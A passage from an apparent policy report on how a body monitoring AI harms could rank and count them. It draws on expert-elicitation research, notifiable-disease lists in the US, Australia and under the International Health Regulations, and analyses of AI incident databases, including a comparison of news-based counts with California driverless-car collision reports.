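| Ben | 1 of 10 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Carla | 7 of 10 | 2% | 0.000009 | 3.20 | 0.00003 | 0% |

Ben is as well calibrated as Ana, but his ranges are too wide to be of much use. Carla's are very narrow and usually wrong. Suppose all three estimate the chance that cloned-voice fraud will cost more than $1 billion next year. Ana says 10%, Ben 30% and Carla 90%. An equal-weight average gives 43%, while the classical model gives 13% because it gives Carla's answer no weight.

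*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. Each study had a panel of four to 21 people and used seven to 17 calibration questions.

In 32 of the 33 studies, weighting by performance gave a higher combined score than equal weighting. That comparison favours performance weighting, since it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Cross-validation is fairer because researchers set the weights with some of the questions and test them on the rest. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about one time in 1,000.

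The performance-weighted combination had the advantage because its ranges were narrower. On questions held back for testing, it was about twice as informative as the equal-weighted combination, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. Multiplying these figures gives 1.5, close to the average advantage of 1.44 in the combined score. The average advantage was 3.36 when the model was tested on the questions used to set its weights. A body that fears false confidence more than vague forecasts could reasonably prefer equal weights.

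Critics had already questioned whether performance weighting's advantage held on new questions. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40.

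Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against his model. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and it then lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts deserve the same weight, so the combination predicts 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives heads a 68% chance and the removed tail 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The test therefore penalises the model on every toss.

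This is a good objection to Clemen's test, but the choice of an 80% split also affects the result. When 20% to 40% of the questions set the weights, performance weighting won in only 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which chance could explain. Colson and Cooke argue that so few questions cannot separate good experts from bad ones. That is plausible, but in a study with ten questions, an 80% split leaves only two for the test. Cooke is also evaluating his own method. More reassuringly, a separate team led by Justin Eggstaff tried almost every possible split in 62 mostly older studies, and performance weighting won in 45 of them.

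Results also vary between panels. In a study labelled "San Diego", performance weighting did worse than equal weighting at every split size. Performance weighting can only favour good forecasters if the panel includes some, and across the 33 studies its advantage over equal weighting was larger when the panel's best expert was well calibrated. The advantage did not depend on the number of experts or calibration questions.

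An AI monitoring body could write calibration questions about the next FBI fraud figures, or about how new models will score on a safety test, and wait for the results. This would show which experts give ranges that are too narrow. But an expert who predicts fraud well may have no special insight into biological attacks. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the outcomes panels are asked to judge are rarely observed, which is why they had to test the method on calibration questions.

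### Ranking risks at a fictional school

Ranking harms also requires value judgements, which cannot be checked against known answers. Dalkey's experiments dealt only with factual questions, but he noted that organisations already used Delphi to divide 100 points among their objectives, much as the French council later did for its disease criteria. He suggested that if such judgements have any substance, two similar groups should usually reach similar ones.

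Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method that makes this kind of consistency easier to test. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) object that earlier exercises described risks in very different ways and did not check whether their rankings were valid or reproducible. In the new method, experts first define the risks and write a summary sheet for each one. Every sheet covers the same attributes, so a reader can compare, for example, the expected deaths from two risks or the uncertainty of the estimates.

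Each participant then ranks the risks as wholes, using the sheets and personal judgement. The participant also states how much each attribute matters, and the organisers use these weights to calculate a second ranking with a weighted sum, as health agencies do. Someone who ranked a rare disaster first but gave little weight to the number of people it could kill would see the conflict and could revise the ranking or the weights. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking, and afterwards each participant ranks the risks again alone.

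The team tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at the fictional Centerville Middle School. Because the school was invented, the researchers could give everyone the same facts, and no participant had a budget or reputation at stake. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a study in which 218 risk managers used both procedures. Their rankings of whole risks were reasonably consistent with the rankings calculated from weights, for both individuals and groups. Morgan and colleagues suggest that both procedures capture an underlying sense of how serious a risk is.

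This is evidence that people can apply their values fairly coherently when they have clear information, but not that the information is right. If a summary sheet understated a risk by a factor of ten, both procedures could still give similar rankings, and every group that read the sheet could still agree. An AI monitoring body that used the method should therefore have outsiders check the sheets before anyone ranks the harms.

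Rankings that are consistent overall can also produce different monitoring lists. Consistency is commonly measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two groups rank five AI harms identically except that two neighbouring harms are swapped. The correlation is 0.9 whether the swap is between first and second place or between third and fourth. But if the body has room for only three categories, swapping first and second leaves its list unchanged, while swapping third and fourth replaces one of the three. A body that tests its own ranking should therefore count how many entries on its list change, as Belgium's health institute did with its top 20 diseases.

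Later work has applied the method beyond the school. An EPA publication list for the Carnegie Mellon project includes a chapter on food safety, and other researchers have used the method to study which homeland security threats most concern the public. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security used a version to compare cross-border threats as different as terrorism, counterfeit goods and invasive species. Officials reached a consensus on which threats stood out. This agreement is encouraging for a body that has to compare fraud with biological attack, but it does not show whether the officials chose the right threats.

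### Rare harms and the step from ranking to monitoring

None of these designs tests judgements about very rare events. If one panel puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at one in 1,000 and another puts it at three in 1,000, the chance of 20 years without an attack is 98% under the first estimate and 94% under the second. Seeing no attack in that time would barely help anyone choose between the panels.

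These experiments do not show whether a panel would notice an unprecedented harm missing from the organisers' list, because the organisers chose the questions or risks in advance. In its original form, Delphi starts with an open round in which the panel names the issues that matter, but Rowe and Wright found that experiments on Delphi always skipped this round. A monitoring body should still include an open round, since it takes little effort and the later rounds can discard poor suggestions.

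The experiments also stop once the panel has produced its estimates or ranking. To test whether a better ranking leads to better monitoring, researchers would have to randomly assign ranking methods to monitoring bodies, then compare how much harm each body averted. Few countries have enough such bodies, and most of the harm averted would be hard to measure.

A smaller trial is feasible for common harms. A monitoring body could ask two panels which of ten types of AI fraud will grow fastest, show one panel only the average answers and the other both the averages and the reasons behind them, and compare both forecasts with complaints a year later. It could also record whether banks changed their procedures after each warning. If the banks ignored accurate forecasts, the body would gain more from improving its relations with them than from refining its ranking.

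## How diseases and events become notifiable

When a health agency makes a condition notifiable, somebody must, or by agreement should, report cases of it to a central authority. A priority ranking alone does not oblige anyone to collect data. In 1878, the US Congress authorised national data collection on cholera, smallpox, plague and yellow fever. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) reports that the American list had grown to more than 60 communicable diseases.

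### How a condition joins the American list

State laws require doctors, hospitals and laboratories to report certain diseases to health departments, with details that identify the patient, so that officials can arrange treatment or trace contacts. The departments then send the cases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) without direct identifiers. This second step is voluntary, as CDC explains, and 57 states, territories and cities take part.

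The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), a professional association, recommends which conditions belong on the national list. It drew up the first list in 1951 at a meeting that CDC had requested, according to *Overview* (Richardson, Lichtenstein Cone and Ramadugu, 2023). Anyone who wants to add a condition must write a position statement covering the problem, the goals of surveillance, the data sources and a case definition. A technical supplement translates the definition into rules that a computer can apply. The lead author must be an active CSTE member, which in practice means someone from a state, tribal, local or territorial health agency.

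CSTE's *Position Statements* describes four routes.

| Route | Deadline | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 weeks before the annual business meeting | An active member sponsors the statement |
| Expedited | 3 weeks before the meeting | The issue is time-sensitive and important, the draft is adequate and a committee chair agrees |
| Presidential | Between 3 weeks and 48 hours before the meeting | The council's president considers the issue extremely urgent |
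| Interim | Any time of year | The issue cannot wait for the meeting, and the executive board approves the statement |

Ordinarily, staff and specialists check the draft statement, committee chairs decide whether it should go forward, and the membership comments on it. At the annual conference in June, a steering committee votes on the statement and then separately on whether the condition should be notifiable. State and territorial health agencies make the final decision, with one vote each regardless of population.

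Even then, CDC cannot collect the data until the White House budget office approves the paperwork. The council voted in 2025 to make children's deaths from COVID-19 notifiable from January 2026. In March 2026, CDC was still seeking approval to receive the reports (McIntyre, 2026, *2026 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*). An AI monitoring body that depends on another agency's permission should expect similar delays between choosing a category and getting its first data.

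### Four hours, 24 hours or the next cycle

The council also recommends how quickly health departments should notify CDC. The protocol from CDC (2026) sets three timeframes, each starting when a case meets the criteria for notification.

| Speed | What the health department does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | Telephones CDC's emergency centre, then sends an electronic report by the next business day | Smallpox, SARS, foodborne botulism, anthrax from an unrecognised source |
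| Within 24 hours | Telephones the centre, then reports in the next scheduled transmission | Measles, polio, human rabies, mpox |
| Routine | Sends an electronic report in the next cycle | Lyme disease, HIV, lead in blood, Zika |

How quickly health departments must notify CDC of a disease can depend on the circumstances. They report plague routinely unless somebody suspects a deliberate release, in which case the limit is four hours. They also report a single case of infant botulism routinely, but must report a cluster faster. The required level of proof varies by disease. Departments notify CDC of measles only after confirming it, but of SARS and botulism before anyone has classified the case.

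These distinctions would suit AI harms. A monitoring body could count individual cloned-voice calls every quarter but ask a bank to phone it the same day if fraudsters used one cloned voice against dozens of its customers.

### Zika in 2016

Before 2007, doctors had documented only 14 human cases of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. In May 2015, health officials announced Brazil's first confirmed infection. Brazil later reported a sharp rise in babies born with microcephaly, an abnormally small head, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 1 February 2016. CSTE's *Zika Virus Disease and Congenital Zika Virus Infection Interim Case Definition* (2016) followed 25 days later. Under the usual process, CSTE members would have voted in June, and national reporting would probably have started the following January.

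The council acted before scientists had established that Zika caused the birth defects. Its statement describes the link as not yet confirmed, although the evidence was growing. The council also had to define a case while laboratory tests were still hard to interpret, because antibodies against Zika resemble those against dengue, a related virus.

Suppose a traveller returns from Brazil with a rash. She is a probable case if her blood contains Zika antibodies but no recent dengue antibodies, and a more specific test either has not been done or did not clearly separate the two viruses. She is a confirmed case if a laboratory finds the Zika virus itself, or if the more specific test shows that her antibodies neutralise Zika at least four times as strongly as they neutralise dengue.

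A woman who tests positive for Zika but has no symptoms or pregnancy complications does not count as a case of Zika disease. This rule excludes most infections, since 82% of people infected in a 2007 outbreak on the Pacific island of Yap had no symptoms. The council did not know how many positive tests in healthy people would be false, so it left states to assess those people individually.

According to CSTE's *2020 Interim Position Statement Process* (2020), an interim statement lapses unless members ratify it at their next business meeting. Zika is still notifiable in 2026, on the routine reporting schedule. Its history shows that an agency can start counting a new harm while the cause is uncertain, provided it states what it is counting and sets a date to reconsider.

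### Defined but not notifiable

The council can also adopt a standard case definition without making the condition notifiable. It did this in 2025 for flea-borne typhus, intestinal worms that people catch from soil, and a fever spread by soft ticks. States that choose to count these diseases can count them the same way, but CDC does not publish the figures in its national tables. McIntyre reports that CDC is seeking permission to receive data on the typhus and the worms, and has no immediate plans to collect data on the tick-borne fever.

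This middle status would be useful for an AI harm of uncertain importance. Banks and police forces could agree on a definition of cloned-voice fraud, and those already recording it could compare their figures for a year or two. The monitoring body could then decide whether to add the fraud to its list, without first asking every bank in the country to report it.

### Why conditions rarely leave

CDC says conditions come off the list when surveillance is "not found to be useful". It gives no threshold for usefulness, and removals, like additions, need a position statement. In the changes for 2026, the council added COVID-19 deaths in children and Oropouche virus disease, and removed only dengue-like illness, a subtype of dengue. CDC's system now returns an error if a state submits a case of dengue-like illness. CDC's *2023 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2022)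 summarises five additions and mentions no removals.

State lists can also be slow to shrink. Colorado Medical Society's *Revised disease reporting regulations, webpage, and posters* (2026) reports that Colorado's latest revision removed one condition, encephalitis, and added none. For 18 other pathogens, the state stopped requiring doctors to report cases but still requires laboratories to do so. This is a sensible alternative to removal when a laboratory would find the same cases anyway.

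These examples suggest that adding a condition to a list is easier than removing one, but a few revisions cannot show how many conditions remain through inertia. Whether anyone would act on a report is a better test of whether a condition remains through inertia than whether cases still occur. Smallpox has not occurred naturally since the 1970s, yet it belongs in the four-hour group because a single case would set off an emergency response.

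Whether a listing continues or ends by default probably matters too. An ordinary listing continues until somebody writes a statement against it, whereas an interim listing ends unless members vote to keep it. A body that can monitor only a few AI harms would be wise to prefer listings that end by default.

### Australia's 48-point assessment

Australia uses a score to help decide which diseases should be notifiable. The Communicable Diseases Network Australia (CDNA) *Protocol for making a change to the National Notifiable Diseases List* (2015) allows network members, the network's expert committees, chief health officers and health ministers to nominate a disease for addition or removal. A panel then assesses the disease. The panel must include a laboratory expert, someone from a local public-health unit and a technical writer, who records the reason for every score.

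The panel awards up to four points on each of 12 criteria. The first nine concern priority and the last three concern feasibility.

| Criterion | What earns four points |
|---|---|
| Need for a public-health response | One case requires immediate follow-up |
| Use for prevention programmes | The data are critical for monitoring a programme, or the disease has a global elimination target |
| Vaccine preventability | A national immunisation programme exists |
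| Importance for Indigenous health | The disease occurs almost only in Indigenous communities, or is a priority for them |
| Emergence | The disease is new and spreading rapidly |
| Potential for outbreaks | Large, widespread outbreaks are possible |
| Severity and cost of one case | Death is the likely outcome, or the cost is high |
| Preventability | An effective measure exists and people use it |
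| Public or political concern | Cases would cause a sense of crisis |
| Definable case | An acceptable laboratory definition exists |
| Complete data | Reports would cover most or all cases |
| Other surveillance | No other system tracks the disease |

The protocol recommends notification for a score of 26 or more, further consideration for 15 to 25, and no notification below 15. Vaccine-preventable diseases gain points, which avoids a fault in the German ranking, where diseases ranked lower for being under control. But none of the criteria measures the number of cases, and public concern carries as much weight as severity. The first nine criteria, which cover priority, offer 36 points, so a disease could pass the threshold on these alone even if nobody could agree on what a case was. A monitoring body would do better to require a workable case definition than to let points on other criteria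 make up for the lack of one.

The panel's judgement can override the score. The protocol's example is unspecified flaviviruses, mosquito-borne infections that may score low because they are rare and mild, even though watching for new ones is very important. AIDS, by contrast, does not need its own entry because doctors already report HIV. The network adopted this scoring system because its previous criteria were vague and allowed assessments to vary too much.

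If the network accepts a panel's recommendation, the recommendation goes to a committee of senior health officials, then to the federal, state and territory health ministers, and finally to parliament. In an emergency, the federal minister can add a disease temporarily without consulting the states or waiting for an assessment. But a listing has no practical effect until the states and territories make the disease notifiable under their own laws.

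### The international rule

National lists of named diseases can miss an outbreak of an unfamiliar one. The International Health Regulations, which bind most of the world's countries, therefore combine two lists of diseases with a set of questions that officials can apply to any event. A country has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. If the event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the latest changes to the Regulations.

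Annex 2 of the regulations sets out how to decide.

| Event | What the country must do |
|---|---|
| A case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS | Notify at once |
| An event involving cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever or a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, Lassa or Marburg | Answer the four questions |
| An event involving a disease of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever or meningococcal disease | Answer the four questions |
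| Any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause | Answer the four questions |

The diseases in the first row are always-notify triggers, which a country must report before anyone knows how much harm will follow. For everything else, officials ask:

1. Is the public-health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
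4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Zika is on neither list, but its arrival in Brazil in 2015 would have met the test. Officials could reasonably have answered no to the first question, since the illness seemed mild and nobody had yet linked it to birth defects. But Zika was new to the country and mosquitoes could carry it across borders, so the answers to the second and third questions would have been yes. The rule is useful for new threats because countries do not have to establish severity before they notify.

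The guidance on the first question also covers events that have caused few or no human cases but pose a significant risk. An AI monitoring body might similarly want reports of near misses. The fourth question differs from the others because it concerns how other countries will react. Answering it may also remind officials that notifying could reduce their country's tourism and exports.

The 2024 amendments direct countries to apply the questions in particular to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though 11, including the United States, rejected them. The regulations already covered events of unknown cause, so the change is modest, but it makes the early signs of another pandemic like COVID-19 harder to overlook.

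There is little evidence on how well officials apply the questions. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve the results. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, found it was still unclear what kinds of event reach the national offices responsible for notification and how those offices decide what to pass on.

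### How many cases reach the count

Making a disease notifiable does not ensure that people report it. In North Carolina, Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues found that fewer than half of cases were reported for 49 of the 53 diseases they evaluated. *Endemic, Notifiable Bioterrorism-Related Diseases, United States, 1992–1999* cites US estimates of reporting completeness that range from 9% to 99%. Doctors report severe illnesses such as plague more fully than mild ones, and many do not know what the law requires of them.

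*Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases* describes several reasons why cases go unreported. Some infected people have no symptoms, others do not see a doctor, and doctors sometimes make the wrong diagnosis or fail to report the case. Only about one in five dengue infections causes symptoms. If half of the patients with symptoms saw a doctor, and doctors recognised 80% of those cases and reported half of the ones they recognised, 1,000 infections would produce 40 reports. Stigma also keeps patients away, particularly those with sexually transmitted diseases. Victims of sexual deepfakes may stay silent for the same reason, so a body that compared AI harms by the number of reports would probably underrate sexual deepfakes.

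Completeness of reporting also varies between countries. *Evaluation of underreporting of salmonellosis and shigellosis hospitalised cases in Greece, 2011* cites 99.0% for Germany, 95.8% for Sweden and 82.0% for Italy, all much higher than its own estimates for Greece. It associates completeness near 100% with electronic reporting. A country that improves its reporting system may therefore record more cases and appear to have an outbreak.

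Reporting rules differ between US states, which complicates comparisons. A nationally notifiable disease is not necessarily reportable in every state. For coccidioidomycosis, a fungal lung infection, Arizona and California send CDC only confirmed cases, while the other states, where the disease is less common, also send probable ones. Comparing raw totals would therefore understate how much more common the disease is in Arizona and California.

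Revising a definition can also distort a trend. The new American definition of campylobacteriosis, a gut infection, accepts laboratory evidence alone, which should raise the count. It also extends the period in which repeat infections count as one case from 30 days to 90, which should lower the count. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 totals therefore won't be enough to tell whether the disease became more common.

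### What AI monitoring lacks by comparison

Disease reporting has these weaknesses even though it can use laboratory tests. A blood test can show whether a patient has measles, but few AI harms have an equivalent. Software can estimate whether a recording is synthetic, but a victim of voice fraud may have no recording to test. An investigator can seldom show from one refusal letter that a system decides benefit claims unfairly, and has to compare many applicants.

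Health agencies also legally require the people who see cases first to report them. Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, but these apply to the companies that provide it, which may never learn what happened to a victim. Bank staff and police officers are closer to the harm, but they generally have no duty to report that AI was involved. Such a duty would make the count depend less on which victims decide to complain, although North Carolina's figures show that the data would still be incomplete.

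The CDC estimated that notification takes a state about 20 minutes per response if its system is automated and two hours if it is not. A monitoring body that wants regular reports from banks should therefore try to get them from the banks' existing fraud systems before designing a new form.

The third gap, the lack of agreed case definitions, is the easiest to close. A definition for cloned-voice fraud could use the same levels of certainty as case definitions for infectious diseases. A case would be suspected if a victim sent money after hearing a voice she recognised and the real person denied making the call. It would be probable if she also had a recording that an examiner judged synthetic. It would be confirmed if investigators found the cloned audio on the fraudster's device, or if a software company's records showed that someone had generated it.

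The definition should be used only for counting. CDC warns doctors not to use surveillance definitions to diagnose patients, and similarly, a bank should not refuse to reimburse a customer because her case is only suspected. If the body published the three levels separately, readers could see whether a rise in fraud came from confirmed cases or from more people suspecting that a voice was fake.

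## What AI incident records show, and what they miss

Few people who see AI harm have a duty to report it, so most public records of it begin with a news story. Two large collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, compile these stories into entries that anyone can count. Ranking harms by the number of entries can be misleading, even though the counts are free and look objective. When researchers compared one of these collections with mandatory reports on driverless cars, they found little agreement between the two on when the risk had changed.

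### Two ways to turn news into incidents

The public submits news articles, legal allegations and other public documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that an incident can be an alleged harm or a near harm, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD would class near harms as hazards.

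The editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. The database has one entry for the scandal, although each family's case could have been counted as a separate incident. Paeth and colleagues find it equally hard to say when the harm began and ended. Chatbots raise a similar problem, because one fault can affect thousands of users in nearly the same way. The people who run the database have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

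The OECD's monitor relies on software to collect and classify news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the label given to most of them. For example, if two of three articles describe only a possible harm, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. Another model writes the summary and compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file to check for duplicates.

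The OECD's system analyses about 1,000 events a day. Its methodology page gives the number kept as around ten in one place and 30 in another. Because so many events are irrelevant, even a small error rate matters. If the models wrongly accepted 1% of the 970 or so events they should reject, they would add about ten false entries a day, a large number compared with either figure.

The OECD's monitor collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to be misclassified as a separate event, so a fraud that returned to the news at trial might be counted twice. The OECD also does not verify the stories. In one case, its classifier described an account of job losses as "unverified and anonymous" but still labelled it an incident because it reported actual harm.

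The two methods produce very different totals. The OECD had listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026, while the AI Incident Database had reached entry number 1,618 by the end of July. A harm could therefore look ten times as common in the OECD's collection as in the database only because the methods differ.

### Deciding what harm occurred

An entry shows that somebody reported a harm, but a monitoring body also needs to know what kind of harm it was and whether AI caused it. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, designed a harm taxonomy for this purpose. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes how two annotators classify each incident independently, then colleagues review the answers and check a random sample before publication.

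The annotators answer a long series of questions, many with "yes", "no" or "maybe". They decide whether there was tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, and whether it fell on a specific victim who could in principle be identified. They also judge whether the incident involved an AI system and whether the system's behaviour can be clearly linked to the outcome. Separate questions cover intangible harms, such as discrimination or a breach of civil rights.

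In the example of the mother who sent $9,000 after hearing her daughter's cloned voice, the loss and the victim are clear. But without a recording of the call, the annotator can answer only "maybe" on whether AI was involved and whether it led to the loss. Intangible harm is even harder to classify, and Paeth and colleagues say annotators often cannot know whether it occurred or merely could have. Repeatedly revising the definitions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET classifications.

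Language models can classify the whole collection. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that calls a model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns categories from MIT's risk taxonomies. The second rates severity for ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. It receives only structured facts about the harm, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

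The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful test, in which two human reviewers and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The humans often disagreed about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more (0.56) when assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but four of the eight models matched the reviewers' final risk-level labels less often than chance would predict.

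After the team clarified its instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five classifications. The reviewers agreed little on severity, however, so matching them there shows little. The comparison also favours the model, because the team compared its answers with labels the reviewers had settled by discussion, but compared the reviewers' answers with each other before they had talked. The team also wrote and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. It plans a larger study that will check the results on separate incidents. Until then, a body can reasonably use such tools to sort reports by subject, but it should read the reports itself before relying on a severity score.

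### What the counts show in 2026

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups them by theme.

| Theme | New entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 | 13% |
| Driverless cars, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
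| Sexual imagery and abuse | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or unsafe content | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading these numbers as frequencies. During the period, he noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and searched local coverage for earlier cases. Fourteen of the 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo. Without them, the theme would fall from second place to joint sixth. Its rank therefore reflects his search more than any change in actual events, although the search also preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored.

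The entries also differ enormously in size. Of the 27 on scams, one covers a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, and another covers a software platform used by criminal networks with $75 million in proceeds. The count is also a poor guide to how common such scams are. The FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, from one country, average about 5,600 every three months, or roughly 200 times as many.

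The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that malicious actors account for more incidents than any other risk domain over the whole history of the database, and that the vast majority of these incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by AI systems that were not capable or reliable enough fell. Software that generates video, voices or images is now involved in about half of all incidents.

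Very few of the recent malicious incidents are classified as cyberattacks, yet the experts in MIT's Delphi survey ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks and as their top concerns. Both findings can be right, because the experts were judging what could happen by 2030, and because companies have reasons to keep a successful attack quiet, while a deepfake of a celebrity is public from the start. A monitoring body therefore cannot tell from a low count whether attacks are rare or hidden.

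### Six phases and three corrections

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn more from these records by using ideas from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not count infections exactly, but they could often tell whether an outbreak was growing or settling down. The paper similarly proposes placing each type of AI harm in one of six phases, based on its level of risk compared with its own average and the trend over three months.

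| Phase | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | Count of zero |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic | Low level, rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology | Rising, at any level |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level | High level, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less damage | Middle level, not rising |
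| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild | Low level, not rising |

These rules do not test for mitigation, even though four of the six phases are named for whether mitigation is present. A harm that became less common because criminals lost interest would count as "mitigated" even if nobody had done anything about it.

Before applying the rules, Abraham and colleagues aim to correct the counts for three distortions. The first is that reports can arrive long after an event, which makes the counts for the latest months too low. If half of all incidents normally reach the database within a month, and the database holds 10 from last month, the corrected estimate is 20. The average delay was 170 days for driverless cars, while half of the reports on deepfakes since 2021 arrived within a day.

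The second correction is for exposure, or how much people use the technology. If driverless cars have four incidents in one million miles one year and six in three million the next, the count rises by half even though the rate per mile has halved.

The third correction is for media attention. Analysts use a statistical model to estimate how incident counts vary with Google searches for the subject, so that they can subtract the effect. In the deepfake data, a month with searches one standard deviation above average had an estimated 88% more incidents than its other features would predict. The estimate is imprecise, and chance could explain it. Searches may also rise because harm has risen, in which case the correction would hide some of the harm it is meant to reveal.

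### Driverless cars: two records of the same risk

Driverless cars allow an unusual check on news-based records. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and also report their mileage. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which listed 75 incidents involving driverless or driver-assisted cars between July 2014 and February 2025.

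The two records overlap from January 2019, and from then on the database had no more than four incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

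Abraham and colleagues then assigned a phase to every month, once from each record. The phases matched in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates cover only 74.) An estimated 9.7% of months would match by chance. This estimate comes from multiplying the two records' shares of months in each phase and adding the products. The first phase adds nothing to it, because that phase covers 54% of months in the database and none in the state record.

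Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

= (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097)

= 0.056 ÷ 0.903

= 0.062

The kappa of 0.062 means that the news and the state's record agree on the phase only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents. These months could not match, because companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. In the other 39 months, the records agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, so the database did only slightly better than chance even in months when it had incidents.

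Risk estimates based on news coverage can also rise when the actual danger falls. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state record dropped from six to eight a month to almost none. But average risk calculated from the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because coverage had surged. The increase was not statistically significant, but a regulator who relied on the database would have seen no sign that the danger from Cruise's cars had largely gone.

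The severity ratings were no more reliable. The paper used a rating of national-security impact as a stand-in for severity, and only three of the 75 incidents reached "substantial". One was a dispute over whether Tesla had misrepresented what its cars could do. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 ranked lower.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the database. Its incidents come from several places and include Tesla cars under human supervision, while the state record covers only tests in California. Journalists also have little interest in most reported collisions, and a body concerned only with serious crashes might not need them. The test also did not use all three corrections, because mileage figures existed only for December 2020 to November 2024 and the team did not adjust for media attention. The result is therefore stronger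 evidence against raw news counts than against the corrections.

The mileage figures show why exposure matters. Over those four years, the database had 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat while the rate appeared to fall, though neither trend was statistically significant. Over the full record, which goes back to 2014, incidents rose by about 44% every three years in one of the paper's models. Companies were driving many more cars, so without the mileage, that rise could be mistaken for evidence that the cars were getting more dangerous.

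### Deepfakes: a break that depends on the denominator

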